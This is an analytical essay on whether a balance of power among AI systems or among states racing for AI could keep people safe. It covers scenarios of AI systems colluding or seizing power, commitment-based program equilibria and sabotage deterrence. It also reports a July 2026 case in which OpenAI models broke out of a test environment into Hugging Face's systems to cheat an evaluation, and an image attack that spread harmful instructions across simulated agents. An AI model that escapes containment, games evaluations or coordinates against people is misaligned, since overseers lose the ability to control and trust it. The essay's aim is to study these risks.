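Theorists can learn most from the agents that started with no knowledge of politics. Hughes and colleagues' agents had only rewards to learn from, so their failure to ally is good evidence that a shared interest in an alliance isn't enough to produce one. Language models, by contrast, were trained on text that includes the theory. In Chupilkin's games, GPT-5 described attacking as the "risk-dominant" choice and Gemini wrote that it would use backward induction, both terms from game theory. When such a model behaves as a theory predicts, it may be repeating what it was trained on. Researchers could check by changing the payoffs so that the familiar answer is wrong, and by describing the game in unfamiliar terms.

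The results are weaker evidence about states. Chupilkin warns against applying them directly to real governments, which have bureaucracies, publics and much to lose. Comparisons with people would help, but *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* did not include human players. Payne cites one comparison, by Max Lamparth and colleagues in 2024, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Relying on such models to simulate that crisis would have made war look too likely.

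With AI systems in use, people want to know how the models themselves behave, so it doesn't matter whether the models resemble governments. But small changes in the set-up can change that behaviour a great deal. When Duffy and colleagues rewrote one small *Diplomacy* player's instructions to make it more aggressive, it went from winning three games in ten to winning nine in ten. GPT-5.2 looked harmless in Payne's games until it faced a deadline. To learn how its agents will treat a stronger or weaker rival, a company would have to test them with the instructions, tools and deadlines they will have at work.

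## Would many AI systems of similar power hold one another in check?

Nobody can yet test a world in which many AI systems, built by different companies, can do most of what people can, though a company can test how its own agents treat a rival. If no system is much stronger than the rest, they might restrain one another, and people might be safe among them. Peace among the systems wouldn't be enough to keep people safe, because the systems could get along with each other and still take everything from people. This section therefore considers both whether one system comes to dominate and whether people survive with some control over their lives.

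In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge uses "monotheism" to mean that one system controls everything and "polytheism" to mean that many systems of roughly equal power coexist for a long time. He notes that most discussion has assumed monotheism, at least until recently.

### Why several systems might be safer than one

A dangerous AI system would find it harder to overpower people if they had help from other systems nearly as capable as itself. Those systems could notice its preparations, warn people, or defend what it attacks. They wouldn't need to care about people to do this, since a rival that conquered the world would threaten them too.

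Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, defends this view in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others released in April 2025. In one of its endings, a system called Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in 2030 and kills almost everyone. Buterin objects that the leading system gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate testing by 3, and stronger immune systems by 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, so a disease that each patient would otherwise pass to 15 others would reach fewer than one and die out. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors and filters in buildings.

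These defences can deter an attack without being perfect. Suppose a system controls 40 per cent of the world's resources and would lose them all if it attacked and failed. On average, it gains from attacking only if its chance of taking all the rest is above 40 per cent.

Buterin lists three conditions for this. The attacker must not control local police and defences, must not be able to disable them by hacking, and must not be able to persuade people that they don't need them. He is more optimistic than most security experts about preventing hacking, because he expects developers with capable AI to find the flaws in their software before they release it.

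He calls his broader programme "d/acc", for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. It means speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves without handing more power to a central authority. In *d/acc* (2025) he acknowledges that where defence is hard, the likely result is a war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest. So his case for having many systems depends on defenders having the advantage, because spreading AI widely without improving defences would only give more groups the means to attack.

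Somebody also has to pay for the filters. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one critic asks why the defences wouldn't already have been in place, and points out that even Covid-19 didn't lead to massive investment in them. Buterin concedes that some of his measures may be unrealistic on a short timeline, but replies that the scenario's own technology would make them much easier to build. That would lower their cost, but it wouldn't give any particular government a reason to act first.

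### Why several might be no safer

The systems might not stay equal for long. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a leading project could get far enough ahead to dominate the world, especially if AI systems became good at improving AI. The same lead matters more when progress is faster. A project six months ahead of its nearest rival would have a system about 1.4 times as capable if capabilities doubled every year, but 64 times as capable if they doubled every month.

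Rivals can often copy a leader. Buterin mentions the Chinese company DeepSeek, which trained a model close to the best of its time for about $6 million. This is good evidence that methods spread over months, but weaker evidence that rivals could keep up with a leader whose decisive improvement takes only weeks.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think people could lose even if no single AI system wins. Several superhuman systems could make a deal that leaves people out, because people would have little to offer them. In *AI 2027*, the leading American and Chinese systems make such a deal and create Consensus-1 together. The best reply is that such a deal requires the partners to trust each other. In Wagner's model, and in Niou and Ordeshook's, the victim survives because its potential attackers can't trust each other.

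In 2021, the mathematician Andrew Critch described how AI could endanger people without any attack or conspiracy. In his story, companies hand their management over to AI because those that do so outcompete the rest. The automated companies trade more and more with one another and gradually use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. No single company is to blame, because any that held back would lose its place to a competitor.

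Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, compare this kind of competition to a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten catch all the fish. If careful systems controlled 90 per cent of an economy and grew by 5 per cent a year, while careless ones controlled the rest and grew by 10 per cent, the careful systems' share would fall to 47 per cent after fifty years.

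But for most of those fifty years the careful systems are the majority, and they could make carelessness unprofitable by fining careless systems or refusing to trade with them. Human governments already do this to polluters, with mixed success. Critch's story therefore depends on both competition and a failure of regulation. It also shows that a balance among the companies could last the whole time without protecting anyone outside it.

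### Copies as rivals

Five AI systems act as five separate safeguards only if they don't all fail together. Suppose each has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, meaning that it won't attack people and will help stop any system that does.

| What it takes to protect people | One system | Five independent systems | Five identical copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least one is safe | 80% | 99.97% | 80% |
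| Most are safe | 80% | 94% | 80% |
| All are safe | 80% | 33% | 80% |

The bottom row applies when a single attacker can do irreparable damage whatever the others do. In that case, five independent systems are much more dangerous than one. In the upper rows, five independent systems are much safer than one, but copies of the same system give no extra protection.

Real systems would fall somewhere between independent and identical. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect many agents to run on a small number of similar models, because few companies can afford to train the best ones. Different models also have overlapping training data, which sometimes includes other models' output. An attack that exploits a shared weakness can spread quickly. In one experiment they describe, a single manipulated image spread harmful instructions through a simulated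 network of up to a million agents, and the number of steps this took grew only logarithmically with the number of agents. If the number of affected agents doubled at every step, it would reach a million in about twenty steps.

Similar systems may also find it easier to cooperate. An agent facing its own copy can reason that the copy will probably make the same choice, so it does better to cooperate. This could prevent wars between AI systems, but it could also help them act together against people.

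Systems don't have to be copies of one another to reach an arrangement that harms others. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. According to a study that Hammond and colleagues cite, profit margins rose by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors. The algorithms had apparently learned not to undercut each other, so drivers paid more. Keeping petrol prices high is a much smaller matter than dividing the world, but the case shows that nominal rivals can begin to cooperate without anyone having planned it.

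### Fear, theft and speed

In Niou and Ordeshook's theory, A's and B's fear of being next protects C. AI systems might not have this fear. If A and B care more about achieving their goals than about their own existence, they could replace themselves with a joint successor that pursues both their goals. Neither would then fear being next, so C would lose its protection. Consensus-1 is roughly this kind of successor. The hard part is checking that the successor really has the agreed goals, which AI systems may find as difficult as people do.

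An AI system can also gain power without taking any from another. Seizing chips or data centres deprives their owner of them, as seizing territory does, but a thief can copy software and leave the original in place. Suppose A, B and C hold 45, 30 and 25 units of power. If A gains 20 by copying C's software, it has 65 out of 120 and has crossed the one-half threshold, although B and C have lost nothing.

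In Wagner's game, C survives because B has time to turn against A before A absorbs too much. An army takes weeks to occupy a province, but a hacker could take over rented computing capacity in minutes. B might react just as fast if it is also a computer. People would probably be too slow to make a counter-offer unless they had already instructed a system to make one for them. If power depends mainly on factories and power stations, everyone has more time to react.

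### Programs that read one another

All the models of shifting coalitions under anarchy rest on the assumption that nobody can enforce a promise. Computer programs may be able to make promises that need no enforcement. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how in 2004, using a Prisoner's Dilemma that two players play only once:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cooperates | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 5 |
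| A defects | A 5, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

A and B each gain by defecting, whatever the other does. So both defect and get 1, although both would prefer 3.

Now suppose that each player submits a program to play for it, and that each program can read the other's text before choosing. A submits a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If B submits the same program, both cooperate and get 3. If B submits anything else, A's program defects, and B gets at most 1. So neither player gains by changing its program alone. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. Nobody has to enforce the promise to cooperate, because each program carries it out.

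This program is fragile, since one extra space in B's text would make it defect. Later programs respond to the other program's behaviour instead of its exact text. In 2014, Mihály Bárász and colleagues described one that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a simpler one in 2018. With a small probability, say 5 per cent, it cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two of these meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulations happens to cooperate without simulating further. That choice is then copied back up the chain, and both cooperate. A program that always defects gets 5 from it one time in twenty and 1 the rest of the time, an average of 1.2, which is much worse than the 3 it would get if both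 cooperated.

Hammond and colleagues say that this kind of transparency has yet to find practical applications. A player has to understand the program it reads and know that this is the program that will run. Today's AI systems consist of billions of numbers that nobody knows how to read as a plan. Two systems could get around this by building a simpler program together and giving it control of whatever they are bargaining over.

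### Who gains from binding promises?

If AI systems could bind themselves in this way, Wagner's warning about enforceable agreements would apply to them, and A and B could safely agree to divide C. But A, B and C could also submit programs that defend any of the three against attack, as long as all three run the same program. Both arrangements can be equilibria.

Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any possible outcome in which each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself against everyone else. If A and B together can destroy C, then C can't guarantee itself anything, so the theorem allows agreements that leave C with nothing. Stronger commitment makes more agreements possible, but it helps an outsider only if the outsider can join one.

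People are at a disadvantage in making binding promises, because nobody can read a person's source code. They could have a program represent them, but they would have to trust it to act in their interests. People can also make binding promises through courts and treaties, as long as AI systems have reason to respect them.

Commitments also make threats more believable. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to have ways of committing themselves that people lack, and to use them in disputes of every kind, from lawsuits to the settlement of space. Suppose two systems are dividing 100 units and each irrevocably commits to fight unless it gets 60. They will fight, although both would have preferred 50 each. Whoever commits first has the advantage, so both have a reason to hurry. Hammond and colleagues compare rigid commitments to Perimeter, a system the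 Soviet Union built to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if its leaders were dead. The guarantee strengthened deterrence but left little chance to correct a false alarm.

### Could people and AI systems strike a bargain?

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein treats people and AI systems as two sides in a possible war and applies the bargaining model that Fearon developed for states. He assumes that the AI systems have goals that conflict with people's, can plan strategically, and are about as powerful as people.

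Like states, both sides should prefer a deal to a destructive war, but Goldstein gives three reasons for thinking there is still a significant chance of war.

One reason bargaining can fail is that the two sides may disagree about who would win a war. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of everything. If the AI systems put their chances of winning at 70 per cent, and people put their own at 60, then they expect to get 56 and 48 per cent of the original total from war. These shares add up to 104 per cent, so no deal can give both sides as much as they expect from fighting. Bargaining breaks down once the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125 per cent. Someone who thinks AI systems can never be more than obedient tools will put people's chances at 100 per cent, and no deal is then possible if the AI systems put theirs above 25.

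States make such mistakes too, but they can learn from past wars. People and AI systems have never fought a war, and Goldstein points out that a score on a multiple-choice test is little help in predicting who would win one.

AI systems would also be growing stronger, which gives people a motive for preventive war. Goldstein worries especially that a model trained with more computing power could suddenly gain a new ability. (Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many reported jumps of this kind disappear when researchers give partial credit for nearly correct answers.) He also thinks that disputes over off-switches and self-improvement leave little room for compromise, because any compromise would shift power. This may be too pessimistic, since Chadefaux's two states always avoid war if they can negotiate over power itself. A limit on how fast AI systems improve would be a bargain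 of that kind, though people would have to be able to measure the improvement.

The third reason is about how bad a war would become. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit their attacks and 0.1 if neither does. If only one limits its attacks, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Restraint is better only if a side thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to show it too. States have found obvious limits, such as not crossing a border or not using nuclear weapons. AI systems might have no territory or civilians that people could agree to spare in return for the same restraint, and their data centres might be inside human cities.

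He proposes better tests of AI capabilities, limits on their growth, and perhaps a territory for AI systems, such as Antarctica. He also suggests building AI systems with very different designs, so that they struggle to act together. He borrows Thomas Schelling's example of a man with six bullets who holds off a mob of twenty because the mob can't coordinate. But these proposals conflict. If AI systems can't act together, nobody can sign a peace agreement on their behalf. And giving them a state of their own would help them to organize.

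Goldstein's argument for a bargain also depends on the two sides being fairly close in power. He excludes systems vastly stronger than people because they would not bargain with us, just as people don't bargain with ants before stepping on an ant-hill.

### When would anyone need people?

If AI systems outgrow people but not each other, people's safety may depend on whether some of the systems need them as allies. In Niou and Ordeshook's terms, people have to be essential to some winning coalition. Suppose that people have 10 units of power:

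| Power of the AI systems | More than this wins | Are people essential? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 45, 45 | 50 | yes, because either system wins with their help |
| 30, 30, 30 | 50 | no, because any two systems win without them |
| 40, 30, 20 | 50 | yes, because 30 and 20 need them to beat 40 |
| 80, 60, 40 | 95 | no, because 60 and 40 can now win alone |

Equal power among the AI systems does not guarantee that people will be needed. People can break a tie if the number of systems is even, but if it is odd, they are essential only if they are stronger than a single system. Between the last two rows, the systems all double in power and keep the same proportions to one another, but people stop being needed.

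The answers would change less abruptly if fighting were less decisive, because people's help would always improve somebody's chances a little. Even if people are essential, they may have to give up much of what they have in order to survive.

People could also be protected by something other than their strength in a fight. As long as only people can run mines, power stations and chip factories, an AI system that destroyed humanity would soon stop working itself. That protection lasts until machines can do those jobs. One of the systems might also reliably act for people, and their safety would then depend on its position among the others.

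Trade could also give AI systems a reason to keep people around. Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose letting AI systems make contracts and hold property, as corporations do, to reduce the risk of catastrophe. A system that earns money or other benefits by working with people has more to lose from a war with them. But this works only while the system gains from the trade.

Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* that such trade could stop. In their model, each agent, human or AI, repeatedly spends its money on its own products or those of others. It gets a fixed benefit per dollar from each seller and cares about its long-run average benefit, which depends partly on how much of the money it spends comes back to it.

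With two agents, A and B, the model works as follows:

1. A spends a fraction p of its money on B's products in each round, and B spends a fraction q on A's.
2. In the long run the flows between them must be equal, so A ends up holding q/(p + q) of all the money.
3. Suppose B spends everything on A's products, so q is 1. If A buys only from itself, it eventually holds all the money. If A also spends everything on B's products, it holds half.
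4. Buying from B therefore has to give A at least twice as much benefit per dollar. If A gets 1 from its own products and 1.8 from B's, it ends up with 0.9 by buying from B and 1 by not buying.

If an agent in a group of three or more serves its own needs better than any of the others could, it will never buy from them. Money they spend on its products doesn't come back to them, so they stop buying from it too if they can get by without it. Cai and colleagues consider two powerful AI systems and two people. If every buyer gets more per dollar from either AI system than from either person, the two groups don't trade with each other in any equilibrium, so the AI systems are useless to people however capable they are.

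The main weakness of this result is that it assumes a fixed benefit per dollar, so people can't lower their prices. In ordinary trade theory, even someone who is worse at everything can find work, because better workers gain by concentrating on what they do best, but Cai and colleagues leave different types of product to later work. Even in ordinary trade theory, though, the work may not pay enough to live on. If an AI system could earn more by covering a field with solar panels than by hiring the people the field feeds, it could outbid them for the land.

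Nobody in the model can take anything by force either. People who lose the AI systems as trading partners keep trading with each other as they did before. Outside the model, AI systems that no longer bought anything from people would not lose any suppliers by seizing what people own.

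## Could a balance between states hold in a race to build advanced AI?

AI systems able to take whatever people own would probably first appear in the United States or China. Well before that, a government with a lead in AI might use it to dominate other governments. The race could make one state a hegemon, and it could also lead to war between nuclear powers. Trying to prevent hegemony can raise the risk of war, because the best-known plan for doing so relies on threats to attack a rival's data centres.

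### How a small lead could grow

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most of the mental work people do, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI far better than people at nearly all of it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American think tank IAPS, describes how the kind of runaway lead that worried Bostrom could make one state dominant. A state that has automated its AI research and pulled ahead can interfere with rivals' projects while it builds up its economy, industry and finally armed forces.

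*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) warns that a state leading the AI race could undermine nuclear deterrence, for example with much better missile defences. The state could promise to use its AI peacefully, but it would face a commitment problem because its rivals might not trust the promise. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that Russia would rely on such a promise from the United States.

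AI already helps the companies that build it with their research, but people disagree about what will happen as it takes over the rest. Hendrycks and Khoja call research done entirely by AI an "intelligence recursion". They say that most projections have a recursion producing superintelligence within months to years, and that most leading AI companies are planning for one. Governments should take the possibility seriously given those plans, although companies that need investors also have reason to be optimistic.

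The political scientist Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects a long series of small steps instead, with faster progress in some fields than in others. Discoveries take time to test, and new weapons take time to manufacture. The pace depends heavily on how much of the work AI can't speed up. If AI makes half of the research a hundred times faster and the other half takes as long as before, the research overall goes only about twice as fast. If AI makes 95 per cent of it a hundred times faster, the research overall goes about 17 times as fast.

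An essay in Lawfare argues that even a real lead probably wouldn't last, because rivals have always copied new weapons and software is even easier to copy. But rivals can catch up this way only if they have time to copy.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that if one state makes a bid for dominance through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project rather than wait to see whether it succeeds. Because each state knows this, none should try. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, and argues that it already describes the situation of the leading AI powers.

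A rival could start by secretly sabotaging the training of a new model. If that failed, it could escalate to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and eventually to wider hostilities. This is a form of balancing in which the weaker state only needs to hold the leader back, without finding an ally or catching up.

For this to work, at least four things have to be true:

- Rivals can detect a dangerous project in time.
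- They are able and willing to stop it.
- Both sides know roughly what would provoke an attack.
- An attack on a data centre doesn't grow into a war.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states would find it harder to observe one another's progress than the theory assumes. False alarms are also a danger. Suppose that 5 of every 100 projects are real bids for dominance, and that analysts recognize 90 per cent of those but mistake 5 per cent of the harmless projects for bids. For every 100 projects, they would raise an average of 4.5 correct alarms and 4.75 false ones, so a government that attacked after every alarm would be wrong more than half the time.

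Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centres are hard to hide and that security at most AI companies is poor enough for spies to learn a lot. They accept that bad intelligence makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. This is a fair defence of the proposal, but it gives less support to the claim that the threat of sabotage already keeps the balance, because deterrence depends on the intelligence that states actually have.

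It is also doubtful that rivals could stop a project. Mazarr, of the American research organization RAND, says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about smarter-than-human AI, doubts that sabotage would stop a project either, because developers can go back to an earlier copy of a damaged model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In exercises Abecassis has taken part in, players acting for the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects. This slowed the projects, but he had not yet seen it stop one.

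Sabotage that only delays a project may not deter a state from pursuing it. Suppose a project costs 10 and would bring its owner 100 if it succeeded. The owner should go ahead if the project has more than a 10 per cent chance of surviving sabotage, so rivals would need at least a 90 per cent chance of stopping it to deter the owner. RAND researchers have pointed out that if the only penalty is losing the project, a state that gives it up voluntarily loses the same thing.

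Hendrycks and Khoja have two good answers. Data centres depend on chips from fragile supply chains, which powerful states could block for months or years. Protecting a project against every kind of attack would also take money and effort away from research, so the threat of attack slows a determined state even if it doesn't stop it. They want MAIM to give states some years to arrange inspections, a more modest aim than permanent deterrence.

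The obvious red line is an intelligence recursion, but Abecassis thinks it would come very late and might leave rivals too little time to respond. Progress towards it is also gradual. If AI does 60 per cent of a company's research this year and 65 per cent the next, no single step seems worth a war. Qin took its neighbours' territory in similarly small steps. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work with vague red lines, and that nobody has tested how destructive a cyberattack on American infrastructure would have to be to provoke nuclear retaliation. But everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas a foreign government might not notice that a company had automated a little more of its research.

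### Should data centres be easy to attack?

Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War because it depends on data centres that can't survive a first strike, whereas nuclear deterrence depends on weapons that can. Each side would have to watch the other constantly and be ready to attack before it was too late. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that MAIM works by pre-emption and compare it to American attempts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. But unlike Iran, China and the United States have nuclear weapons with which to answer an attack.

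This leads to opposite advice about protecting data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a state that heavily hardens its data centres could appear to be preparing a bid for dominance. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if projects became resistant to sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which would be far more dangerous. Mazarr wants states to disperse and harden their AI infrastructure, promise not to attack each other's, and prepare society for accidents and misuse. Frelinger and Mueller also put resilience first in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026).

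Each side is right about a different danger. Well-protected data centres help to keep the peace by making a surprise attack less tempting, but they also make it harder to stop a state that is about to dominate the others. If Mazarr is right that progress will be slow and uneven, no state will suddenly get that far ahead, and protection is the better choice. If a recursion could make one state dominant within months, leaving data centres vulnerable might be worth the added risk of war, provided that sabotage worked.

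There is little sign so far that the threat of sabotage restrains anyone. Abecassis asks why, apart from export controls, states aren't already threatening or sabotaging each other's AI projects. They may be doing it secretly, or they may not yet think a rival is close enough to superintelligence. Either way, both countries are still investing heavily, and according to Mazarr, neither is acting as if a decisive moment were near.

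### Root's games

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the rivalry between the United States and China as a series of games. In the first, which is played only once, the economy grows most if both countries cooperate. But the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so in equilibrium each sabotages the other.

The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses nuclear weapons as a simple example of the same problem. Building them costs 1 unit. If only one state has them, it takes 2 units from its rival, but if both have them, neither can take anything.

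| | B holds back | B builds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds back | A 0, B 0 | A −2, B 1 |
| A builds | A 1, B −2 | A −1, B −1 |

If B holds back, A gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. If B builds, A loses 1 by building too and 2 by holding back. A therefore does better by building in either case, and the same is true for B. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to build, although both would be better off if neither did.

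Root next adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might make possible. If the only state with the weapon could take 10 from its rival instead of 2, its net gain from building would be 9 instead of 1, and the rival would lose 10 instead of 2. Both states still build, but persuading either to trust the other is now much harder.

Repetition normally makes cooperation easier. Suppose that if one state breaks a truce, both build in every later year. With the original numbers, the state that breaks it gains 1 now and loses 1 in each later year, so the truce can hold if both states value next year at least half as much as this year. With wonder weapons, they have to value next year at least 90 per cent as much.

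Root nevertheless finds that repetition makes the competition worse. One likely reason is that AGI could end the game before anyone is punished. Suppose next year matters 95 per cent as much as this year, but there is a 20 per cent chance that AGI arrives first and makes punishment impossible. Punishment next year then counts for only 76 per cent as much as a gain this year, and a truce over wonder weapons collapses. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* similarly finds that verification deters cheating less as rivals come to believe that AGI is near.

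Adding the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes matters worse again. Each state may strike first out of fear that the other will, as with nuclear weapons at known bases.

Finally, Root adds risks that threaten both countries, including misuse, the spread of dangerous AI, and misalignment, in which AI pursues goals its developers didn't intend. These risks can make cooperation rational. In the simple game, suppose that the expected harm from a catastrophe lowers each state's payoff by 2 if at least one state runs a project, and that a second project doesn't increase the danger.

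| | B holds back | B builds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds back | A 0, B 0 | A −4, B −1 |
| A builds | A −1, B −4 | A −3, B −3 |

If B holds back, A should now do the same. But if B builds, A still does better to build and lose 3 than to hold back and lose 4. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both states hold back and one in which both build. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, and Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* includes another version. Here A should hold back only if it thinks B is at least 50 per cent likely to do so too.

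If a second project doubled the danger, two projects would leave each state with a loss of 5, and A would do better to hold back no matter what B did. Martin and Kelly argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. Whether they are right depends on how large the danger is and how much a second project adds to it. Even if restraint is an equilibrium, each government may need some assurance that the other will choose it.

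The incentive to race also depends on how much more coming first is worth than coming second. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries, one of which is certain to develop AGI. Each can accelerate by giving less attention to risk. Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 4, and accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 80 per cent. Accelerating then brings an average gain of 0.3 × 6, or 1.8, before counting the added risk. If AI spreads so easily that coming second is worth 9, the gain is only 0.3. Export controls on chips may slow a rival down, but they also make second place less valuable, which gives both countries more reason to race.

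### Two states and a few companies

In *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Adam Segal describes AI as bipolar. The United States had 40 notable models in 2024, China had 15 and Europe had three. In May 2025, the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance, the combined computing power of linked AI chips, and China had about 15 per cent. China trains close to half of the world's top researchers, but the United States attracts the most talented.

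With five times the computing power, the United States would be preponderant if power in AI depended only on chips. But Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who criticized MAIM in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, pointed out in 2025 that the two countries were probably only months apart in what their AI could do. The United States' short lead would matter much more if its computing power allowed it to automate research first.

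The European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states hope to become strong in some part of the industry, such as chips or energy, and depend less on both leaders. Segal doubts that they can catch up if the best models keep needing enormous amounts of money and computing power. They could still matter as allies or suppliers. A country that makes parts nobody else can might be essential to a coalition even if it never trained a leading model.

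American computing power also belongs mostly to companies that compete with one another. If three of them shared it equally, each would have 25 per cent of the world total, more than China has. Segal compares the roughly $3.3 billion that the US government put into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024. This overstates the difference, because it leaves out military research and compares research spending with investment. But companies built the leading models and understand them better than regulators do.

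Segal thinks AI companies are becoming powers in their own right. They can set technical standards before governments do, or cut a weaker country off from their models in a dispute over tax. If one of them achieved superintelligence, it might even be able to seize power. For now, companies need governments' permission for much of what they do. After a dispute with Anthropic over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026. But the government also needed the company's technology. American forces were using Anthropic's model in operations in Iran at the time of the designation.

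Private ownership of the AI industry complicates any agreement between the two states. According to *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, a government that can't see what its own AI industry is doing can't prove to a rival that it is keeping its promises. Licences, facility inspections and registers of computing power would therefore be useful for foreign policy as well as domestic safety.

### When the danger threatens everyone

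If advanced AI could destroy every state, one might expect states to unite against it as they would against a hegemon. In *We're all going to die?*, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026) examines this question through the work of his former student Nathan Sears (d. 2023). Sears thought that threats such as nuclear war and AI had created "survival interdependence", in which each state's survival increasingly depends on what others do. He warned that governments can make such threats worse by treating them as matters of national security.

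A state that fears its rival's AI can restore the balance by building its own faster, but if the technology itself is dangerous, that makes both states less safe. States can unite against a hegemon because it is a separate actor, but an AI that might escape control could come from any state's own project. To guard against that, each state would have to restrain itself as well as its rival.

Gunitsky doubts that anyone could deter such an AI the way states deter one another. Nuclear deterrence works because each country can destroy the other's cities, while an AI has no population or territory to lose. People could threaten to switch it off, but that deters only a system that expects punishment and cares about its own survival. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to cheat on an evaluation. Gunitsky asks how anyone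 could have deterred them beforehand.

He finds a closer parallel in the relations between governments and their armies. An autocrat who fears a coup promotes loyal officers over able ones and keeps units from communicating, which makes the army safer for him but worse at fighting. Safety measures can likewise make AI less capable, so rivalry can discourage states from adopting them. Suppose two states have forces of 100 and 90, and precautions against a coup weaken an army by a fifth. If only the stronger state takes them, it falls to 80 and loses its lead. If both take them, they have 80 and 72, and their relative strength is unchanged.

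Two states could therefore slow down or accept stricter safety rules together without either falling behind. But both would have to believe the danger was real, and Gunitsky notes that estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity are personal judgements, because there are no past cases to count. Suppose a state would lose 50 in a catastrophe and gain 1 from building AI alone if nothing went wrong. A government that thinks its project has a 1 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe should build, while one that thinks the chance is 5 per cent should not.

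Even governments that agree about the danger may be tempted to cheat. *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* finds that fear of a shared catastrophe prevents some cheating, but that detection is needed to deter a state from cheating to reach AGI first. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972, each could use satellites to check for forbidden launchers and radars. Satellites can also find a large data centre, but they can't show what a company is training inside it.
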